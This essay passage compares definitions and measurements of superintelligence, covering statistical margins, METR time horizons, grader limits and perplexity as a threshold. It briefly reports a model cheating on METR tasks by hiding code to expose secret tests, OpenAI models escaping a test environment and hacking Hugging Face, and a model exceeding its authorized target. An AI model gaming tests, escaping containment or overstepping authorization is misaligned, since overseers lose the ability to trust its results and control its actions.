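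The result also depends on the size of the population. If the best person is one in a million, they are at about 4.8 and the target rises to about 14.3. For superintelligence, the group therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT, a US college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the job in question. This makes professions of different sizes comparable, but the population is now imaginary, so a tester can't sample it as they could the real one.

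The AI Futures Project has changed its definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matters when comparing its forecasts. In the earlier work, the AI had to match the company's best researchers as if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. In December it only had to match their productivity. The group also says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the milestones for research are more solid than the one for superintelligence.

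### A margin that statistics can detect

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale that runs from fixed automation at level 0 to AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. The name refers to a scale that ranks civilizations by the energy they use. At level 5, an AI system and a group of experts do the same tasks under the same conditions and price limits. A scoring rule grades each result from 0 to 1. The tester sorts the tasks into families and calculates a margin for each:

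margin = average advantage ÷ (standard deviation of the advantage ÷ √number of tasks)

The advantage on a task is the AI's score minus the experts' score. The expression in brackets is the standard error, which estimates how much the average advantage would vary by chance from one batch of tasks to another. In Chojecki's example, the pass mark is 2. If the AI and the experts were equally good, a margin that high would occur only about 2% of the time.

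Suppose the AI's average advantage is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.25. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025, and the margin is 0.08 ÷ 0.025 = 3.2, so the AI passes. On 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.05, and the margin is 1.6, so the same AI fails. It would need at least 40 tasks to pass. Chojecki allows families of as few as five tasks, so the test's designer can decide whether this AI passes by choosing the number of tasks.

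A very large test creates the opposite problem. With 10,000 tasks per family, an advantage of 0.005 is enough for a margin of 2. The test would confirm that the AI is better than the experts, but few people would call half a point out of a hundred "greatly" better. Statistical significance measures how sure a tester can be that an advantage exists, but is a poor guide to its size. Requiring a minimum advantage, such as 0.2, would fix this, but somebody would have to justify the number.

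Chojecki requires the AI to pass in every family, which makes luck matter more. With 100 tasks in each of 20 families, an AI whose true advantage is 0.08 in every family will have an average margin of 3.2, but in any one family it has about a 12% chance of falling below 2 by bad luck. If the families are independent, it passes all 20 only about 9% of the time, even though it is better in every one. With 400 tasks per family, it would almost always pass.

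The margin is also only part of the first of six conditions. The others include scores of at least 0.9 for coordination between agents, well-calibrated beliefs about the world, and good work done per dollar. The system must also keep improving itself without sharply diminishing returns. A system that was far better than any expert might therefore not qualify if it had stopped improving. That is an odd result for a definition of superintelligence, since people don't become less intelligent when they stop learning.

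Chojecki has not released the benchmark or tested a real system, and the paper's results come from simulations with invented numbers. A tester would first have to write the tasks and recruit the experts. Chojecki also allows the best existing automated system to take the experts' place, which would make the test cheaper but would no longer compare the AI with people. Even so, this proposal comes closest of the six to instructions a laboratory could follow.

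### Better than any mix of people

Economists have a different reason to define superintelligence. They want to know when AI would change how companies work, and companies combine people with different strengths. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give each person a score for each productive skill and one for coordination, meaning how well that person works with others. A company's profile is the average of its members' scores on each measure. The "convex hull" of human capabilities is the set of all profiles that some mix of people could reach, and an AI is superintelligent if it dominates that whole set.

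In one worked example with two productive skills, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer scores 1 and 9. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which heavily penalizes a weak skill, so each person alone reaches only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat every individual in the example at overall competence but would lose to the team if it coordinated no better than the team did. A benchmark that compared the AI only with individuals would not show that the team was more competent.

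An average can never exceed the highest score in the group, so to dominate every mix on every skill, an AI has to beat the best individual at each skill. An AI that scored 6 and 6 would be more competent than the team of coders and writers, but it would not be superintelligent, because the coders would still be better at coding. This makes the definition as strict as Zuckerberg's "in every way", at least for the skills on the list. An AI that might easily pass with two skills would fail if wine tasting were added and even one sommelier was better at it.

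The coordination score determines whether a larger company is more productive per worker. In the example, coders and writers score 0.75 and specialist coordinators score 0.97. If the score is below 1, each extra worker eventually causes meetings and misunderstandings that reduce output by more than the worker adds. A company of people who score 0.75 does best with six workers. If the score is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the company grows, so one giant AI company could take over a large enough market.

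Imas and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether a superintelligence must have a coordination score above 1. Their general definition requires only that the AI dominate every human mix, but their example adds the coordination requirement. An AI with a coordination score of 0.98 and two other scores of 12 would beat every person at everything and meet the general definition, but it would count only as "supercompetent" in the example.

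The full comparison is out of reach because nobody has scored every person at every skill on a scale that also fits machines. Coordination is much more practical to test. A lab can give the same job to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model, with the same compute for each copy, and measure how total output grows. Imas and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include such measurements. They cite estimates that put the exponent relating output to the number of agents between 0.48 and 0.68 for current AI teams, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 39% to 60%. They caution that these figures probably understate the value of AI teams because they ignore how much sooner a team finishes.

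### One system, six verdicts

Heron is a hypothetical AI system. In a test with 20 families of 100 tasks, it beats a group of experts by 0.08 in each family, with a standard deviation of 0.25. It outperforms every living person at 97% of cognitive tasks. It could do 95% of American remote jobs within the AI Futures Project's limits on compute. Its lead over the best professional is half that professional's lead over the median. In a month it solves problems that would take 50 experts a year, but a research field of 20,000 people would get further in a decade than Heron would in a year. Doubling the number of copies raises their total output by 50%.

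| Definition | What decides the case | Is Heron superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | A large research field still outperforms it | No |
| Legg-Hutter score | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark | No verdict |
| Morris and colleagues | It beats every individual at 97% of tasks | Yes, if 97% is enough |
| AI Futures Project | Its lead over the best professional is half the reference gap, and it needs to be twice | No, but it is a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI |
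| Chojecki | Its margin is 3.2 in every family | Yes on the margin, but it must also meet the other conditions |
| Imas and colleagues | People are better at 3% of tasks, and its copies coordinate poorly | No |

With 25 tasks per family, Heron's margin would fall to 1.6, and it would no longer meet Chojecki's definition. If its developer taught the copies to work together better, Heron might overtake the research field and meet Genewein and colleagues' definition. It would still fail the economic definition until it caught up on the remaining 3% of tasks.

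Heron counts as superintelligent only under the two definitions for which any reliable advantage is enough. A lab could also come closest to applying these two, using a few hundred experts and a well-designed set of tasks. To show that a system is *greatly* superior, as Bostrom's definition requires, a tester would need either a comparison group that nobody can assemble or a scale that extends far beyond any human score.

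## Why is it hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed?

Even if all the labs accepted one definition and somebody paid for a proper test, they could still get the date of the crossing wrong by years. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, it improves gradually, and it helps the people it is compared with. Models also become too capable for the tests to measure, and eventually too capable for people to grade.

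### The weakest task sets the date

If a superintelligence has to beat people at every task, a system qualifies only once it beats them at the last one. The table shows the years in which two invented labs first beat the best human at each of five tasks.

| Task | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2027 | 2029 |
| Writing software | 2027 | 2029 |
| Diagnosing illness | 2028 | 2030 |
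| Negotiating contracts | 2029 | 2030 |
| Teaching young children | 2036 | 2031 |

If all five tasks are required, Lab B reaches superintelligence in 2031 and Lab A in 2036. If any four are enough, Lab A gets there in 2029, a year before Lab B. Which lab is first depends on the rule about exceptions, although the models are the same in both cases.

Real models have been just as lopsided. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an AGI score out of a hundred, with ten points for each of ten cognitive domains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics and at reading and writing but poorly at speed, and both models got zero for storing long-term memories. The total doubled in two years, while a score that counted only the worst domain would have stayed at zero.

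Those models are now old, but their successors are uneven too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The two scores are not on a common scale, so they don't prove that the model is worse at using a computer than at mathematics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by giving six models real tasks from Hong's employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general ranking.

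Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, but some matter much more than others. A system that can't judge wine is still useful almost everywhere, whereas one that can't remember last week will fail at most jobs that last a month, however brilliant it is over a few hours. On the ten-domain score, a model with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would get 90%, which sounds close to complete. A tester could avoid overlooking such a gap by listing the permitted failures in advance, or by testing whole jobs, since a job goes wrong if any ability it depends on is missing.

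### A line on a continuous scale

Genewein and colleagues' scale of intelligence has no natural break. They also think a series of changes is more likely than the one great change many people expect when human-level AI arrives. If they are right, outsiders may see no single event that shows the threshold has been crossed.

People already disagree about whether AI has reached the lower threshold of AGI, even though they can see the same models and test results. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, while some think current models have gone beyond that. Genewein and colleagues take a position in between, judging current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet AGI.

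Philosophers call words like "superintelligence" vague. "Bald" is vague too, since no single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, but it is still a useful word. When a legal or financial decision depends on a vague boundary, people stipulate an exact one. A voting age of 18 works well because it is the same for everyone and nobody can move it to suit a particular candidate, even though people don't suddenly become wise at 18. Labs and governments could stipulate a line for superintelligence in the same way, and it could still be useful despite being partly arbitrary.

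A birth certificate shows the exact day a person reaches voting age, but every measure of AI ability has a margin of error, so it can't show exactly when a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85 points, the best models gain two points a month, and a test is accurate to within ten points either way. The test can then date the crossing only to within five months either way, so a lab that seems to be three months behind may have crossed first. A stipulated threshold is good enough for a rule such as "report any model that scores above 85", because a report that comes a few months early does little harm, but it is much less suited to judging which lab won a close race.

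### People get better tools

A lawyer who needs eight hours to review a contract might need only one with an AI assistant. If testers measure difficulty by how long a person takes, a model that can barely do the review now gets credit for a one-hour task instead of an eight-hour one, even though its ability hasn't changed.

OpenAI's April 2026 definition compares a model with people who can also use AI, so whether the model counts as a superintelligence can depend on whether it has been released. While a lab keeps its best model to itself, those people have only last year's models, and the new one may pass. Once the lab releases it, they can use it too, and if they do better with it than it does alone, it no longer qualifies.

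The obvious fix is to limit people to the technology of a fixed year, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they chose 2010. The choice of year matters a great deal, because a mathematician with 2010 tools has search engines and algebra software but no chatbot, while one with 2025 tools has GPT-5. A later year makes the comparison easier to arrange, since plenty of people still remember how to work with that year's tools, but it sets a higher bar for the AI.

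Human skill can change even when a test fixes the tools people may use. After ten years of relying on AI, radiologists or programmers may be worse at working without it than their predecessors were. A model could then beat unaided workers in 2035 partly because their skills had declined. To keep this decline from affecting the comparison, testers can record human results now, with the date and the tools allowed, and compare later models with those results.

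A frozen baseline shows whether AI has overtaken what people could do when the baseline was recorded. It is the right choice for a threshold that has to stay fixed. But a hospital deciding how many doctors to employ needs to know how much a doctor with today's tools adds to today's AI, which a frozen baseline doesn't measure. The recorded results also stop being informative once every new model gets full marks.

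### Models outgrow the tests

AI models now commonly get full or nearly full marks on benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 98% in mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, a benchmark can't distinguish a very good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. It also can't distinguish between two very weak models that both score zero, so each benchmark is useful only for the short time when models score somewhere in between.

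METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to get round this with a scale that has no fixed top. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

- t is the time that people take to do the task.
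- h is the model's time horizon.
- b describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the results. Suppose they are 8 hours and 0.6. On an eight-hour task, h ÷ t is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model succeeds half the time. On a one-hour task its chance of success is about 86%, and on a 64-hour task about 14%. People who want more reliability can use the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which for this model is 1.6 hours. These figures don't measure how long the AI itself works, and it may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

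In early 2025 the best model METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models soon reached the end of the scale. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had to estimate the rest. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the task set as nearly exhausted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

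Cheating made the measurements less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it for something other than the skill being tested.

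The full title of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and AI models kept improving on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

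The models did worse at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff found none of the results good enough. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had made some progress at designing evaluations, where METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal notes, as METR acknowledges, that most of the human times in the new set are estimates and that the set has too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

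*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times for the earlier task set. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress. Such an error would affect every lab's models, so it would add more uncertainty to the date a threshold was crossed than to the order in which the labs crossed it.

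METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend in horizons can still show that models are improving, but a doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

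The widest gap is between test tasks and ordinary work. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the 80% horizon were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated estimates were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

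Those ratios probably exaggerate how wrong METR is. Naam calculated his higher figures by converting another capability score into hours, not from METR's measurements. Employees also know their own projects well, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take a newcomer all afternoon, and a model usually knows as little about the project as a newcomer. But that is also true of a model used as an employee, so Naam is right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a manager can give the model a week of ordinary work.

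The usual response to these problems is to write longer and more realistic tasks, but this gets slower and more expensive as models improve. If the current trend held, time horizons would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. Measuring how long people actually take to complete a year-long task would use up 12 of those months. Tests without a maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible, stay useful for longer. So do contests between models, which can still rank them long after people can no longer compete, though they can't show how far above people the winner is.

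### Models outgrow the graders

Even an endless supply of hard tasks is no use if nobody can tell whether the answers are right. In mathematics, a computer can often check them. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

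To check such a proof by machine, the provers write it in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small, simple program then checks each line, so nobody has to understand the argument to know that it is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

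This kind of check can keep up with AI that produces more mathematics than anyone could read. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many written in the formal language Lean, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Together with the Riemann proof, such results are strong evidence that AI can now do things that the best human specialists have tried and failed to do, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because a finished proof doesn't show how much its human collaborators contributed. Lean also can't identify which of the hundreds of theorems it confirms are important.

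Physics calculations are harder to grade because the answer key usually comes from a person. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

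Mistakes in the answer key matter little when models get half the questions right, but they matter a great deal when scores approach 100%. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 96%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts scores higher. The best available remedy is to recheck every question on which a strong model and the key disagree. A few physicists could do this in weeks for 50 problems that each take about a day. It is not feasible for a problem that would keep a research field busy for ten years.

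Rechecking a physics calculation can reveal an error, but people who disagree about philosophy or research strategy may still disagree after long discussion. If graders' opinions are the standard, a model with better judgement than the graders will lose marks where it is right and they are wrong. This probably doesn't explain METR's results, because AI designs that METR's researchers can't use are most likely just poor. It would become a serious worry if models reached the graders' level and the models' scores stopped rising.

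Some work can be judged by its outcome instead of by a grader. For example, testers can check whether a drug cures patients or a forecast comes true. But outcomes can take years to appear. If a system devises a research strategy in 2028 that isn't shown to be better than any human strategy until 2033, testers will date the crossing five years late. A lab could also have another AI do the grading, but a grader from the same developer may share the mistakes of the model it grades.

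The shortage of graders affects training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning works best on answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. The abilities that are hardest to measure may therefore also be the slowest to improve, in which case they would determine when an AI system meets a definition of superintelligence that requires "virtually all" tasks.

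### Claims that a line has already been crossed

In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He added that people used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". He had made a similar claim in June 2025, when he opened his essay "The Gentle Singularity" by writing that "the takeoff has started".

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes no measurement from Altman to support the claim. It does report that a few days earlier, during a test, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get material that would help them complete the test.

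Whether Altman was right depends on what "singularity" means. ABC News explains it as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes rapid and hard to control. AI already improves itself in a weak sense, because it now does a good deal of AI research. But people have used computers to design better computers for decades, so the term "singularity" is not very useful unless the effect is large.

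*Hugging Face 遭駭事件後奧特曼再稱已進入「奇點」，但遭反駁只是忘了幫 AI 設圍欄* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese site TechNews, describes the "singularity" in a stronger sense, as AI passing beyond human understanding and control. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied there that the Hugging Face break-in didn't prove this had happened, and that OpenAI had simply forgotten to fence its AI in. Later evidence partly supports him. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. One test can't show that a model is under control everywhere, but it suggests that OpenAI could still correct this particular behavior.

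In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues explain that ordinary exponential growth never reaches one, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Nobody expects this to happen literally, since something always runs short, and they accept that most people use the word loosely for any very fast takeoff. Identifying even that kind of takeoff would require a series of measurements in which growth kept speeding up.

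Altman did not say that OpenAI had built a superintelligence, and that would have been hard to argue under the company's own April 2026 definition. People with AI help still did better than AI alone at a lot of work. Four months later, METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations that models had designed, and OpenAI reported that its models struggled more with employees' real tasks than with test problems. The models of July 2026 would qualify only under a much looser definition, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill.

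Anthropic has come closer to declaring a crossing that outsiders could check, but its threshold concerns the speed of research, and a lab could pass it well before reaching superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the company's safety policy. Anthropic's AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research, not extra compute.

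In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there had roughly doubled. Although the threshold is written down and includes a number, there is still room to disagree about whether Anthropic has met it. METR compared the year to October 2026 with the year before it, when AI may already have been helping, whereas the policy refers to an earlier period. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers outside the company can't determine for themselves whether the threshold has been met.

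## Could a single number mark the threshold?

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on how well each generation of the company's models predicts text, which AI companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that all developers should use this measure to compare their models and to agree on safety standards. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures and explained why he thought the measure was not enough.

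Such a number is attractive because it requires no expert panel, graders or new tasks, and no model has reached the end of the scale.

### How well a model predicts text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers then look up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and take the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a low score is good. The loss is the average score over a whole text:

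loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(p), added up over all N tokens

- N is the number of tokens in the text.
- p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Perplexity is another way to write the same number:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

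A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a computer can store text in less space if it gives the most likely tokens the shortest codes. Pachocki thinks that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on an enormous amount of data, and that other techniques make use of the intelligence this training produced. This is plausible because a model that has to predict the last line of a calculation will do better if it can do the calculation.

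The test works only on text that the model has never seen. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has used its own internal code since GPT-3.5 and keeps that code out of the training data. The practice was well established before Pachocki wrote about it. *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

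### What OpenAI published

The table shows the losses Pachocki gave and the abilities he linked to them, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, in more detail, in 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The perplexities are based on the assumption that the losses use natural logarithms, as is normal in machine learning. If the losses used base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69.

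| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Linked ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | OpenAI's newest models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | One of those newest models | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Unknown |

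The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the better model could compress the same code into 23% less space. The difference in ability seems much larger, more like that between a chatbot and a mathematician. 杨 describes how OpenAI's staff watched the company's messaging tool as answers appeared, one after another, to questions that researchers had pondered for years.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks people don't yet have the tests to assess them. He also warns that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, partly because AI now contributes ideas for training algorithms. He adds that methods for monitoring AI may not keep up.

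He admits that loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers test on different data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any practical job. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers can greatly improve its work without lowering its loss. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because some tokens are impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is.

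Because that minimum is unknown, it is hard to tell how much progress a given drop represents. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a model at 0.99 would have 0.39 of avoidable loss, and a drop of 0.08 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of it. The same drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss that remained. If the minimum were 0.30, the two drops would remove about 12% and 17%. Pachocki's window could therefore be another step like the earlier ones or be close to the minimum.

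### Doubts about the curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this and other reactions. Yudkowsky's objection is a serious one to using loss as a threshold. Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, which is one reason they like the measure, but Pachocki wrote down the abilities in his table after his colleagues had seen them. Nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities a model will have at a loss of 0.70.

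The list may also overstate the importance of loss. OpenAI's newer models predict text better than its older ones, but they have also had much more reinforcement learning, and the table can't show which of the two produced the mathematics.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. The curve is nearly flat for almost three years, with GPT-5.2 not far below GPT-4, and then falls steeply in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts this is an artifact but accepts that it could be, since OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

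One possible cause of the flat stretch is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two models could predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but have different losses per token. If one tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies usually produce fewer tokens, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they should compared with GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch would come from the new tokenizer.

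Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code. If recent models have trained on more code than their predecessors, their loss on code will have fallen faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this by testing open-weight models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so it made little difference which one he used. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's own small sample.

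### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes Pachocki's openness. In return, he published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model's loss is far lower than its predecessors', and its overall capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

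Readers can't use the two curves to see which company is ahead, because each company tests on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes are comparable. Even comparing steepness takes some care, because in the example of the two tokenizers, the same 10% improvement would lower one loss by 0.08 and the other by 0.10.

Measuring loss per character instead of per token, on one shared test text, would solve most of this. But a shared text is hard to keep out of everyone's training data, and a private one is useful because no other company has it. An outside body could keep fresh text secret and test every lab's models on it, if the labs would hand over unreleased models.

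Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared the losses of several older models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
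| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

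Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. If so, the gains at any given loss should eventually run out. Ivanov's study is the best available evidence on this. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's public capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the best open models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year.

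So improvements outside pretraining account for roughly half of recent progress in open models, and there is no sign yet that they have run out. But 18 months is a short time, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The result might also change if a limit on loss meant that labs could improve models only outside pretraining.

### How a capability index works

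A capability index is meant to put every model on one scale, even if the models have taken different tests. Researchers need this because models soon score near the maximum on any single benchmark. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the best scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI, and they can hardly go above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

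*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, explains that Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In its simplest form, the formula resembles METR's curve for time horizons:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
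- s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A small example shows how this links separate tests. If s is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, then model Q, which scores 95% on it, has a capability of about 3. Q scores only 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 3. Model P has taken only the easy test and scored 73%, which gives it a capability of 1. Model R has taken only the hard test and also scored 73%, which gives it a capability of 4. P and R have no test in common, but because Q took both, we can place R three units above P on the same scale.

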